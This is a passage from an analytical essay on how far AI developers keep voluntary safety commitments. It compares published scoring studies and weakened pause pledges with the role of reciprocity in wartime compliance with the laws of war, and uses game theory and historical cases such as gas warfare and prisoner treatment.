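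The researchers used only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, such as technical reports, policies and blog posts. Two of them separately scored every case, giving a company the point only if public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. The two agreed on 363 of the 480 judgments (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30 (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 4 points (13%).

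The companies scored highest on marking AI-made sound and images, averaging 92%. Half of them got a full score because they made no models that generate sound or images and so had nothing to mark. The other eight averaged 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16, including Meta, scored zero, and the best three (Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI) scored two out of three. The paper's abstract gives the average as 17% and its results section gives 23%, but only the lower figure fits the companies' individual scores. The scores are low partly because some signatories largely do not develop models and so had few weights to protect, and partly because a company that describes its security in detail may help attackers.

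That excuse does not work for the next worst result, an average score of 34% for rewarding outsiders who report faults. A company that offers a reward has good reason to advertise it, because outsiders won't try to earn a reward they haven't heard of, yet eight companies scored zero.

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6%. Both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring, so the first group's two extra months are unlikely to explain much of the gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. The individual scores support this. Six of the first seven belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, and those six averaged 74%. The seventh, Inflection, signed on the same day but scored 37%, much like the later signatories.

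The method misses unpublished practice, so a company that guards its weights well but says nothing about it scores zero, the same as a company that leaves them unprotected. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required the companies to publish anything, so silence did not in itself break the others. The scores can also be too generous, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for a helpful step even when the company's other conduct went against it. They also ignored leaks and press reports, which left each company in control of the evidence about itself. The scores do not show whether a company acted because of its promise. Wang and colleagues suggest that future signatories publish a report after six months on what they have done, partly so that outsiders can see whether anything changed.

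### Grading nine companies in 2026

The Future of Life Institute asked more broadly how responsibly nine leading companies behave, regardless of what they had promised. Its staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a questionnaire sent to the companies. The evidence covered 37 indicators in six areas, from testing for dangerous capabilities to protecting whistleblowers. Seven outside experts then graded each company in each area from A to F, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades on a scale where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

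| Company | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework | Answered the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | No |

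The reviewers criticized the promises to pause most strongly. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to stop unilaterally if a model came near a danger threshold, and that some now made stopping depend on what their competitors did. The reviewers called this a "moving goalpost", thought it had damaged safety frameworks across the industry, and advised Anthropic and Google DeepMind in particular to reverse the change. The fifth company with a substantial framework, xAI, had thresholds that led to no action in the first place.

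Through the questionnaire, the institute can see some practices that companies do not publish, which Wang and colleagues could not. But the four companies that did not answer it also have the four lowest grades, and outsiders cannot tell how much of that is due to poor practice and how much to missing information. Two of the 37 indicators, whether a company answered the questionnaire and whether it endorsed an October 2025 public statement on superintelligence, also have little to do with how it handles its models.

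The grades do not measure whether companies kept their promises. Z.ai has no published framework and still got a D- for its framework, because the reviewers took Chinese regulation into account. A company that had promised little could keep every promise and still fail. The comments on pause pledges are more useful here than the grades, because they compare companies with their own earlier statements.

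### Breach, revision and vagueness

A commitment can fail in three ways. In a breach, the company breaks a rule that is still in force. In a revision, it openly changes the rule. When a rule is vague, its wording leaves unclear whether the company is keeping it.

Zhipu.ai clearly broke the promise it made in Seoul to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that the company, now called Z.ai, still had not published one. This breach is easy to see because the promise named a document and a date. Most of the other promises are harder to check. For example, a company that let too many employees have access to its weights would break the White House commitment on security, but outsiders would probably never know.

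The best-known revision came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pause commitment. The change was public, so critics could object to it, and the Seoul text allows companies to change their approach if they explain why. Hague Convention IV requires a year's notice for withdrawal, but the Seoul commitments have no notice period, so a company can abandon a rule as soon as it becomes a burden.

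Developers have revised other promises too. The Future of Life Institute reports that between 2024 and 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually reversed earlier bans on military uses of their models.

The White House commitments mention "protecting children" without saying what that requires, so the text lets Meta claim it complied and a critic claim it did not. Looking at evidence up to the end of 2024, Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point because it worked with Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, two organisations that fight child sexual abuse. They also noted that end-to-end encryption on Meta's platforms, which keeps everyone but the sender and recipient from reading messages, prevents the detection of such abuse.

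Vagueness has been the most common of the three. It affects most of the White House list, the Seoul promises on transparency and much of the 2026 agreement, while clear breaches are few. Two researchers who had studied the White House text closely and used the same criteria disagreed at first on almost a quarter of their judgments, and they named ambiguous wording as a main cause. When Morrow scored the conduct of armies, he could record how clearly each violation broke the law. Many of the AI commitments would score low on clarity whatever the company did.

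Developers that promised to stop have most often failed by revising the promise, and four companies have weakened theirs. This is partly because these promises were among the most precise in the industry. A company that expects to reach a precise limit has to keep to it, break it or change it, a choice that a company with a vague promise never faces. The visible failures are therefore mostly those of developers that promised something definite. Breaches are probably more common than the record shows, since companies have good reason to hide them and vague wording makes that easier.

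## Reciprocity between enemies

Some AI developers now make their promises to stop depend on what their competitors do. Warring sides have long kept rules on similar conditions. For example, an army may spare captured soldiers because the enemy holds some of its own. Such an arrangement needs no authority above the two sides, but it works only if each side can see what the other does, can punish violations, and expects to keep facing the other for some time.

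### Responding in kind

*Reciprocity in International Studies* (2010), an encyclopedia entry, describes reciprocity at its simplest as responding in kind to what another actor does. Readers can easily confuse it with reprisal, deterrence and self-restraint. A reprisal is a single breach meant to bring the enemy back to the rules. A side that practises reciprocity may carry out reprisals, but it may also abandon the rule with no hope of restoring it. Deterrence means discouraging an act by threatening to punish it. The punishment can be something other than a matching breach, such as a trial after the war, and the side making the threat need not keep the rule itself. Self-restraint means keeping a rule whatever the enemy does. An observer cannot tell self-restraint from reciprocity until one side breaks the rule.

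In *Expectations of Reciprocity in the Law of Armed Conflict*, the political scientist Bryan Peeler (2016) distinguishes negative reciprocity, which answers a violation with a violation, from positive reciprocity, which extends protection to an enemy who has no legal right to it in the hope that the enemy will do the same. Peeler also separates the reciprocity that states write into a treaty from the reciprocity they practise as a policy, whatever the treaty requires. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 removed the most obvious reciprocity from the text, but governments could still practise it.

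### When restraint pays

Game theorists study this kind of problem with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Suppose two armies decide every month whether to keep a rule. An army that violates the rule while the enemy keeps it gets T, the temptation. If both keep the rule, each gets R, the reward for mutual restraint. If both violate it, each gets P, the punishment. An army that keeps the rule while the enemy violates it gets S, the sucker's payoff.

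Suppose that in a month of war an army gets T = 5 if it alone violates the rule, R = 3 if both armies keep it, P = 1 if both violate it, and S = 0 if it alone keeps it. An army then gets more by violating the rule, whether the enemy keeps it (5 instead of 3) or violates it (1 instead of 0). In a war lasting only one month, both armies would therefore violate the rule and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had kept it.

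In a longer war, each army can make its restraint conditional on the other's. Suppose each keeps the rule until the other breaks it, and then never keeps it again. Whether this threat is enough to prevent violations depends on how much the armies care about later months. The discount factor, d, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value of a payoff next month relative to the same payoff now. It is low if leaders are impatient or the war will probably end soon.

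If both armies always keep the rule, each gets R every month, which is worth

R + dR + d²R + … = R/(1 − d).

An army that violates the rule gets T this month and P in every later month, because the enemy stops keeping the rule too. That is worth

T + dP/(1 − d).

Restraint holds if the first amount is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − d) gives R ≥ T(1 − d) + dP, and solving for d gives

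d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The numerator is what an army gains in the month it cheats, and the denominator is that gain plus what the army loses in each later month. With the payoffs above, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5, at which restraint and violation are both worth 6. If d reflects only the chance that the war continues for another month, a d of 0.5 means that the war will last two months on average. Reciprocity can therefore sustain restraint even in short wars, provided each army notices violations at once.

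Detection is often slow. If an army can violate the rule for four months before the enemy finds out, it gets T for those four months and P only afterwards, so the condition becomes d⁴ ≥ 0.5. This means d must be at least 0.5^(1/4), or about 0.84, which corresponds to an expected war length of just over six months. An army that expected a four-month war would keep the rule if the enemy could see violations at once, but break it if the enemy needed four months to find out.

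The threshold also depends on the payoffs. It rises to 0.75 if a one-sided violation brings 9 instead of 5, and to 0.95 if mutual violation brings 2.9 instead of 1, which makes it nearly as good as mutual restraint. If an army prefers a war in which both sides ignore the rule to one in which both keep it, no value of d is high enough, because the threatened retaliation would leave that army better off.

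*James Morrow, Order Within Anarchy*, a post by the law professor Eric Posner on Morrow's book, describes two situations in which a state might break a law of war. In the first, the law puts the state at a disadvantage, so the state gains by ignoring it even if the enemy does the same. In the second, the law puts the enemy at a disadvantage, so the state cannot expect the enemy to comply.

Morrow reaches a similar result with a formal model in which violations improve a side's chance of winning a battle but increase both sides' losses from fighting. If neither side gains from its own violations, the two sides need no agreement. If only one side gains, an agreement will probably fail, because the other side does not want to retaliate. The threat of retaliation can sustain an agreement only if both sides gain from their own violations but lose more from the enemy's. The two sides cannot both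 prefer a war with violations, because violations increase both sides' losses and can improve one side's chance of winning only by reducing the other's.

Even when d is high enough, restraint may never begin. Two armies that expect violations from each other will both commit them, as the soldiers do in Morrow's battlefield model.

### False alarms and bright lines

The armies in this calculation always know what the other has done. Real armies face noise, meaning violations or false alarms that look like enemy policy but are not. A pilot may hit a hospital by mistake, or a few soldiers may shoot prisoners against orders. Early in 1942 Japan said it would apply the 1929 convention on prisoners of war, with the necessary changes. The camps were behind Japanese lines, so the United States and its allies could not check whether it did and had to judge Japan by what they saw on the battlefield.

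If each army mistakes compliance for a violation in 2% of months, at least one of them will do so in about 4% of months (1 − 0.98²), or about once every 25 months. If the armies never forgive, the first false alarm ends restraint for good, so even two armies that both want to keep the rule would lose it after about two years on average. These mistakes barely increase the incentive to cheat, since the threshold for d rises only from 0.50 to 0.52.

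Under a milder strategy, tit for tat, each army copies what the enemy did last month. After a false alarm, one army retaliates, the other retaliates in response, and they take turns violating the rule. Each army's average payoff is then 2.5 a month instead of 3, and another false alarm can lead to both violating the rule in the same month.

An army could also retaliate only after seeing violations in two consecutive months. Mistakes would then set off retaliation less than once in a thousand months, but an enemy could violate the rule every other month without being punished. Morrow describes the same dilemma in real wars, where a strong response can start a spiral that neither side wants and a weak one gives the enemy no reason to control its soldiers.

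A bright line, a rule whose violation is easy to recognise, reduces false alarms. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that "no gas" is a simple rule, whereas "some gas" raises questions of how much, where and in what circumstances. Anyone who finds a gas shell knows that the enemy has broken the "no gas" rule, but a ban on excessive harm to civilians can lead to an argument after every air raid. Posner notes that unclear rules can make cooperation break down, but that precise rules are hard to write in advance.

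### How closely enemies match each other

In Morrow's theory, a treaty creates a shared expectation of restraint, and the threat of a response in kind gives each side a reason to meet it. This threat operates mainly between states. Two soldiers who meet in battle will probably never meet again, so neither can punish the other later. But they may still break a rule to protect themselves. In the Second World War, some Japanese soldiers pretended to surrender to lure Americans into the open, and American soldiers and marines responded by ignoring white flags and taking no more prisoners.

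In draft chapters circulated by the IILJ, Morrow compares the conduct of the two sides in 1,066 cases, using his four levels from full compliance to noncompliance. The two sides were at the same level in 580 cases (54%) and more than one level apart in only 76 (7%).

This is less impressive than it sounds, because the scale has only four levels and most cases are in the top two. About 78% would be within one level even if the two sides' conduct were unrelated. The gas cases also make the match look closer, since they account for 79 of the 135 pairs in which both sides complied fully.

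Enemies could also behave alike because they are fighting the same war, and a long and bloody one may make both sides brutal. Morrow's main model controls for how bloody the war was. Because each side influences the other, he also repeated the analysis with an instrumental variable, a stand-in for the enemy's conduct that a side's own conduct should not have affected, and found a similar pattern.

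Morrow also estimated how much joint ratification strengthens this matching. He measured a side's response by how much worse its predicted conduct became when the enemy's conduct fell from high compliance to noncompliance. He reports that responses were 28 to 162% stronger under joint ratification than otherwise, though an endnote puts the lower figure at 26%. The gap was smallest in comparison with democracies in wars where neither side had ratified, and largest in comparison with democracies that had ratified alone, which tended to hold back even if the enemy did not.

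Morrow's published article from this research, *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007), reached the same conclusions about joint ratification and democracies. A survey experiment in Chilton's *The Laws of War and Public Opinion* gives qualified support to the idea that democracies comply when they expect reciprocity.

Responses also seem to come quickly. Morrow estimates that once one side had first violated the rules on an issue, the chance that the other would do so too was over 40% on the next day, about five in six within five days, and 95% within a month. These dates do not show how severe the response was or why it happened. Two armies that had both planned to ignore a rule would produce the same sequence.

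An army that wanted to punish the enemy's policy would have more reason to respond to violations ordered by commanders than to crimes by individual soldiers. Morrow found no significant difference between the responses to each, and the responses to individual crimes may even have been stronger. He suggests that retaliation for individual crimes has a better chance of changing conduct, because it may persuade a government to discipline its soldiers. Another possibility is that armies often cannot tell the two kinds of violation apart, as the account of noise would suggest.

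When an enemy breaks one rule, armies do not seem to retaliate much by breaking a different one. Morrow tested whether unusually bad conduct by one side on one issue went with unusually bad conduct by its enemy on another. Of 28 such links, only five were statistically significant even at a loose standard, and in two of those, worse conduct by one side went with better conduct by the other. Warring sides can apparently keep some rules after another collapses, though Morrow calls this evidence weak.

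The risk of a first violation was highest at the start of a war, fell by more than a third in the first ten days, and was about an eighth of its original level after a year. This contradicts one natural prediction of the theory, that restraint is most fragile when a war is almost over because the future then matters little. Morrow's model makes a similar prediction for a side that is about to win. But Morrow found only nine cases in which a side began serious violations on an issue after a year or more of war, and in none of them was that side clearly winning.

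The model also explains the early violations. An army that would gain by breaking a rule on the first day loses some of that gain by waiting. The armies still keeping a rule after a year are therefore mostly those that had little to gain by breaking it, so their good conduct late in a war is weaker evidence that retaliation deters violations than it seems.

### Why some rules hold better than others

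In Morrow's main model, compliance was about one level lower for the treatment of civilians, where conduct was worst, than for chemical weapons, where it was best. When both sides had ratified the relevant treaty, the enemy's conduct had about as large an effect, but only if it changed from full compliance to noncompliance.

The table lists the issues from best to worst according to Morrow's statistical model. A joint score of 2 is the best possible and 8 the worst. Because the model also accounts for other factors, its order differs slightly from the order of the raw scores.

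| Issue | Pairs of enemies | Average joint score | Who can commit a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | 102 | 2.49 | Soldiers whose commanders issue the weapons |
| Ceasefires | 34 | 3.29 | Local commanders |
| Conduct at sea | 50 | 3.56 | Ship captains |
| Aerial bombing | 80 | 3.39 | Pilots |
| Cultural property | 33 | 4.18 | Any soldier |
| Treatment of the wounded | 59 | 4.24 | Any soldier |
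| Prisoners of war | 85 | 4.64 | Any soldier |
| Treatment of civilians | 90 | 5.09 | Any soldier |

Morrow uses the last column to explain the ranking. A soldier cannot use gas unless someone in command supplies it, so a gas attack was almost certainly ordered from above. But any soldier with a rifle can kill a civilian or a man who is surrendering. The more people who can break a rule on their own, the more violations happen without orders, and the harder it is for an enemy to know whether retaliation is justified.

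The effect of joint ratification seems to depend on how much an issue leaves to individual soldiers. On the four issues that leave least to them, both sides complied fully in 57% of pairs where both had ratified, compared with 37% where neither had. Once violations had begun on those issues, joint ratification made no clear difference. On the other four issues, conduct was better under joint ratification even when both sides were committing violations.

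The ranking fits the noise explanation, but there are only eight issues, and they differ in other ways. For example, gas is awkward to use, and civilians can rarely strike back. A more direct test is whether enemies match each other less closely on the noisier issues. Across all pairs they do. The average gap between the two sides is 0.61 levels on the noisier issues and 0.45 on the others. But among pairs in which at least one side committed violations, the gap is 0.64 on the noisier issues and 0.84 on the others. The noise explanation is plausible, but this evidence does not settle it.

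Morrow's findings on legal clarity are also mixed. If bright lines help, armies should respond more strongly to clearly illegal acts. Morrow reports that clarity has little real effect, since it strengthens responses only when the two sides have not both ratified the treaty. Later in the same chapter, he writes that states respond more strongly to clear violations and treats this as support for the theory. His data were limited, because under joint ratification he found only ten cases in which the violations were in clear legal dispute. The history of particular rules is better evidence for bright lines than these estimates.

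### Truces in the trenches

In the First World War, soldiers on the Western Front practised reciprocity without a treaty and against their commanders' wishes. *Trench Warfare 1914–1918* (1980), by the sociologist Tony Ashworth, describes this using British soldiers' letters, diaries and unit histories. Along quiet stretches of the line, each side avoided shelling the other at mealtimes, held fire while the other repaired trenches, and fired at the same places at the same hours so that the enemy could take cover. Ashworth estimated that an average British division had such arrangements in about a third of its tours at the front.

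The political scientist Robert Axelrod explained these truces as a repeated prisoner's dilemma in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). The same small units faced each other for weeks, so each could expect the other to retaliate for an attack. The two sides were close enough to notice a violation at once, and a unit that came under fire often answered with two or three shots for each one it received. Snipers sometimes shot at one spot on a wall until they made a hole, to show what they could do if they chose.

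Noise was a problem here too, because the artillery behind the lines had less to fear and did not always respect the infantry's arrangements. Axelrod recounts an incident in which German shells landed among British soldiers during a quiet spell. A German soldier climbed onto his parapet, shouted an apology and blamed the Prussian artillery.

The truces declined when commanders ordered frequent raids on enemy trenches. Soldiers could shoot to miss and report that they had fired, but a raiding party had to come back with prisoners or casualties as proof, so neither side could show its enemy that it meant no harm.

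The statistician Andrew Gelman has objected that these soldiers were not in a prisoner's dilemma. A man who put his head up to shoot risked his life and gained almost nothing, so he had reason to stay down whatever the enemy did. If that is right, the truces needed less explaining than Axelrod supposed. Gelman's objection fits rifle fire better than shelling, since a gun crew miles behind the front risked little by firing, and the infantry on both sides pressed their own gunners to hold back.

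### Gas in the two world wars

The use of gas in the First World War shows what can happen when a rule has a gap. In the Hague Declaration of 1899, states promised not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gases. In April 1915, at the Second Battle of Ypres, the German army released chlorine from cylinders and claimed it had kept the promise because it had fired no projectiles. Britain and France also used cylinders once they could. In February 1916, France became the first to fire gas shells, which the declaration did forbid. Germany and Britain behaved far worse towards each other over gas than Morrow's model predicted.

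The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned all use of poison gas in war. In the Second World War, Germany, Britain and the United States all held large stocks of gas, and none of them used it in battle against the others in Europe. In 1942 Winston Churchill warned that Britain would use gas on German cities if Germany used it against the Soviet Union, and in 1943 President Franklin Roosevelt said that the United States would use it only in retaliation.

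Restraint held even after an accidental release of poison gas. In December 1943, German bombers attacking the Italian port of Bari sank an American ship secretly carrying mustard gas bombs, and the gas killed dozens of people. Neither side treated this as the start of gas warfare.

The political scientist Jeffrey Legro offered another possible explanation in *Cooperation under Fire* (1995). He argued that armies in this period disliked gas because it did not fit the way they planned to fight. Gas depends on the wind and slows troops advancing through it. If commanders saw little to gain from gas, it would have taken little to deter them from using it. This would also help explain why Germany did not use its new nerve gases in 1945, when the regime had almost nothing left to protect.

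The best evidence for reciprocity comes from countries that used gas against some enemies and not others. Japan used it extensively from 1937 against China, which had none, but made no comparable use of it against American forces, which had plenty. Italy used it in 1935 and 1936 against Ethiopia, which could not respond in kind, but not a few years later against Britain, which could. Both armies were evidently willing to use gas, so dislike of the weapon cannot explain the difference.

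The ban failed again in the war between Iraq and Iran, although both had joined the 1925 protocol. Iraq began using mustard gas in 1983 to halt Iranian advances, and Iran later used chemical weapons too, on a much smaller scale. An Iraqi general denied using them but said he would not hesitate if he were allowed to and needed to finish off the enemy. Iran could not retaliate strongly enough to stop Iraq. Even when everyone can see the violations, a threat of retaliation does not help if it is too weak.

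### Prisoners as hostages

When both sides hold prisoners, the prisoners are in effect hostages. In the autumn of 1942 Germany tied up British and Canadian prisoners after finding that British raiders had tied up German ones, and Britain responded by shackling German prisoners. Both governments avoided anything worse and eventually settled the dispute. Churchill feared that British abuses could set off a general massacre of prisoners on both sides. Late in the war, when Germany could no longer retaliate, the Allies' treatment of German prisoners got worse, although shortages of food and shelter also contributed.

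*Welcome Guests, or Inescapable Victims?* (2012), by the political scientist Geoffrey Wallace, uses data on all wars between states from 1898 to 2003 to test several explanations for the abuse of prisoners. Wallace argues that fear of retaliation plays some role but does not reliably explain how badly states treat prisoners. The type of government and the kind of war mattered more. Democracies treated prisoners better than other states did. Abuse was worse in long wars of attrition and when the captor wanted to annex territory.

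In wars of attrition, prisoners use up food and guards that an army badly needs. During parts of the First World War, Austria-Hungary spent more on its 1.8 million prisoners than on explosives. A state that wants to keep conquered land has another motive to mistreat prisoners. In an interview with Rutgers, his university, Wallace said that former soldiers threaten a conqueror's hold on new territory because of their age and military experience. He cited the Polish Home Army, which resisted the German occupation, and the insurgency in Iraq after 2003.

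These results are partly compatible with reciprocity. A state that sees a lasting benefit in killing prisoners is strongly tempted to break the rule, so it takes a stronger threat to restrain it. But Wallace's findings count against the idea that armies behave well whenever both sides hold prisoners. For example, the Soviet Union held German prisoners, but this did little to protect Soviet prisoners in Germany.

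American policy towards captured insurgents shows how governments weigh the danger to their own soldiers. In the Vietnam War, the United States gave prisoner-of-war status to captured Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in South Vietnam, although the Viet Cong did not follow the laws of war. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Bush administration refused this status to Taliban and al-Qaeda detainees. Some officials argued that groups which ignored the law were not entitled to its protection.

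Those who think humanitarian law no longer depends on the enemy's conduct see the second decision as a break with American practice. Peeler argues in *The Persistence of Reciprocity in International Humanitarian Law* that both decisions followed the same logic. The Viet Cong and North Vietnam held Americans and could treat them badly, so Washington extended protection, hoping for the same in return. The Taliban and al-Qaeda held few Americans, so refusing them protection carried little risk of retaliation against prisoners.

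Peeler's explanation fits both decisions, but it rests on two wars that differed in many other ways. For instance, the Bush administration badly wanted intelligence from its detainees. Peeler also notes that the officials who denied prisoner-of-war status to the Taliban had argued for most of their public lives against giving it to fighters who broke the law. They might have refused it even if the Taliban had held hundreds of Americans.

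Reciprocity may also depend on the kind of enemy. In *The End of Reciprocity*, the legal scholar Mark Osiel observes that the Geneva rules on prisoners assume soldiers who act from duty and serve in bureaucratic armies that match means to ends. The United States could expect such an enemy to notice good treatment of its captured soldiers and order its troops to reciprocate, but had less reason to expect this of al-Qaeda.

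### Victims who cannot retaliate

Reciprocity protects people only if someone can retaliate on their behalf. In the First World War, Turkish forces committed mass atrocities against Armenian civilians. Russia was at war with Turkey, sympathized with the Armenians and recruited troops from among them, but Morrow notes that it did not respond with comparable atrocities. The Armenians were Turkey's own subjects, and their killers had little reason to fear reprisals against Turkish civilians.

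Morrow also looked at 17 cases in which a side was the first to commit frequent major violations early in a war, although his model predicted that it would not. In at least 11 of them, breaking the rule favoured that side even if the enemy retaliated. France interned 45,000 enemy civilians when war broke out in 1914, while far fewer French people were living in Germany and Austria-Hungary. Ethiopia had too few aircraft to answer Italian bombing in 1935. In 1982 Israel shot down 29 Syrian aircraft over Lebanon without losing any. The Syrian air force then stopped operating there, and Israel could bomb without fear of being bombed in return.

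The United States took a risk when it began unrestricted submarine warfare against Japanese shipping in December 1941, because American merchant ships had to carry troops and supplies across the Pacific and Japan had submarines that could have attacked them. Japan did not use its submarines in this way, and the American campaign gave the United States a huge advantage.

Some armies have held back even though the enemy did not. Morrow lists 16 cases in which one side complied fully while its enemy committed major violations often or on a massive scale. In nine of them, the complying side had little means to respond, as when North Korea faced American bombing. He counts the other seven as deliberate restraint. He describes all seven as cases about the treatment of the wounded, but only five are. France cared for German wounded in the First World War, United Nations forces for North Korean and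 Chinese wounded in Korea, American-led forces for North Vietnamese wounded, and Israel for Egyptian wounded in 1973. The other two cases are Belgium, which did not use gas against Germany in the First World War, and Syria's treatment of Israeli civilians in 1982, which Morrow considers doubtful because the fighting was so limited.

Morrow concludes that one side rarely shows restraint when the other frequently commits major violations. His list leaves out 22 more cases in which one side's compliance was high while the other committed major violations on a massive scale. The restrained sides may have committed some violations, but they did not match the enemy's, and reciprocity alone cannot explain their restraint.

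## Conditional commitments among AI developers

A government that fears being the only one to keep a rule can seek a treaty that binds it only if others join. Hague Convention IV applied only if every belligerent had joined it. Serbia, which fought from the start of the First World War, had signed the convention but never ratified it, so the convention formally did not apply to that war. Most of the belligerents had, however, also joined an older version from 1899.

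The Geneva Conventions of 1949 dropped this condition. Members owe each other the full protections even if a non-member is also fighting, and they owe the non-member the same protections if it accepts and applies the rules.

France, Britain, the Soviet Union and other states ratified the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of gas in war, with a reservation that their promise covered only other members and would lapse towards any enemy whose forces or allies broke the ban. In effect, they promised not to use gas first. The protocol did not forbid stockpiling gas, so they could also prepare to retaliate. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 promise never to use chemical weapons, even in retaliation. The same treaty requires them to destroy their stocks and admit international inspectors, which lets them check on each other.

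The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines binds its members unconditionally and allows no reservations, but members can withdraw. Russia never joined. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, decided to leave, citing the threat it posed. Russia had not attacked any of them, but they were preparing for a war in which they would be the only side without mines if they stayed in the treaty.

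### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic made a similar move in February 2026, when it dropped its pause commitment. That commitment had never been quite unconditional. Williams and Freund point out that a footnote in the original 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, widened the clause to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival without equivalent safeguards had passed, or would soon pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds. In that case Anthropic would also press the US government to act. Many readers still took the commitment as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

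In 2026, Anthropic justified changing its commitment by citing a collective action problem, in which each party does badly by acting alone although all would do well by acting together. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and to benefit the public. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen". Like Finland, it acted because of what it expected others to do.

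When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons that have less to do with rivals. One was that its tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models by then passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, and longer laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had come out. It also cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". A company that cannot meet a standard will fail even if every rival has promised to meet it too, so a conditional commitment can solve only the part of the problem that comes from rivals.

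Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy four times since February, and on 2 December 2026 it still listed version 3.4, in force since 8 July, as current. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what other developers do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its own plans include keeping at least its present protections against chemical and biological misuse, such as filters that block dangerous requests. Its recommendations for the industry are stricter. At the highest threshold, for example, a developer should be able to argue strongly that not even a team backed by a leading state could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following these recommendations on its own.

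An appendix sets out three scenarios in which the position of competitors triggers a commitment.

| Scenario | When it applies | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has a "highly capable" model or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close to one | To delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
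| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence shows that all competitors with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay development and release until it does |
| General upleveling | Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

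In version 3.4, "highly capable" means either that Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or that AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because AI is doing the research. A model that helped someone build a biological weapon would not by itself trigger either promise to delay.

The scenarios also leave out a very plausible case, a close race in which at least one rival has weak safeguards. Anthropic has promised no delay in that case, because it has no lead and its competitors do not all have strong measures. One careless rival frees it from the commitment, much as one ally that had not joined the Hague Convention freed every army from its rules. The requirement for strong evidence of rivals' safeguards makes this more likely. Suppose five rivals were close to such a model, all had strong safeguards, and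 Anthropic had a 90% chance of getting strong evidence about each. If those chances were independent, it would have strong evidence about all five only 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

Anthropic did put some limits on using rivals as an excuse. If it judges that the risk from AI across the industry is high and goes ahead partly because others pose similar risks, its regular risk report must compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it did to encourage regulation. If that argument plays a major role, the chief executive cannot approve the report without the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints directors. Anthropic can still go ahead under these rules, though they make the decision more awkward.

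In April, Anthropic made explicit that it may also hold back when no scenario applies. On 30 November 2026 it announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This step is narrower than the halt to both development and release that the old policy implied, but Anthropic did not publicly make it conditional on rivals doing the same.

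### OpenAI's clause on rivals

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also lets the company adjust its own safeguard requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

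OpenAI's clause resembles the reservations on gas, since OpenAI may relax its rule only after somebody else breaks it. But a state whose enemy had used gas could respond with as much gas as it liked, whereas OpenAI must keep its safeguards stronger than its rival's. If other developers adopted the same clause, none of them could let its safeguards fall below another's. The weakest safeguards would belong to a developer that had never made such a promise, and the others could lower theirs to just above that level.

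Google DeepMind was less specific, writing in February 2025 that its adoption of the measures in its framework might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

OpenAI's clause works best when a rival's act is public, such as a model release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that frameworks like OpenAI's and Anthropic's had mainly covered the release of finished models, not their development. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman* that OpenAI now writes safety cases, structured arguments that a step is safe, before any training run it expects to increase capability significantly. This moves the promise to an earlier and possibly more dangerous stage, where it is much harder for rivals to see whether anyone is keeping it.

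### Where the default lies

The old and new versions of Anthropic's policy are both conditional, but according to Williams and Freund, they start from different levels of safeguards. Anthropic used to start from a high level, which it could lower if competitors did not have similar safeguards. It now starts from a lower level, which it will raise if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

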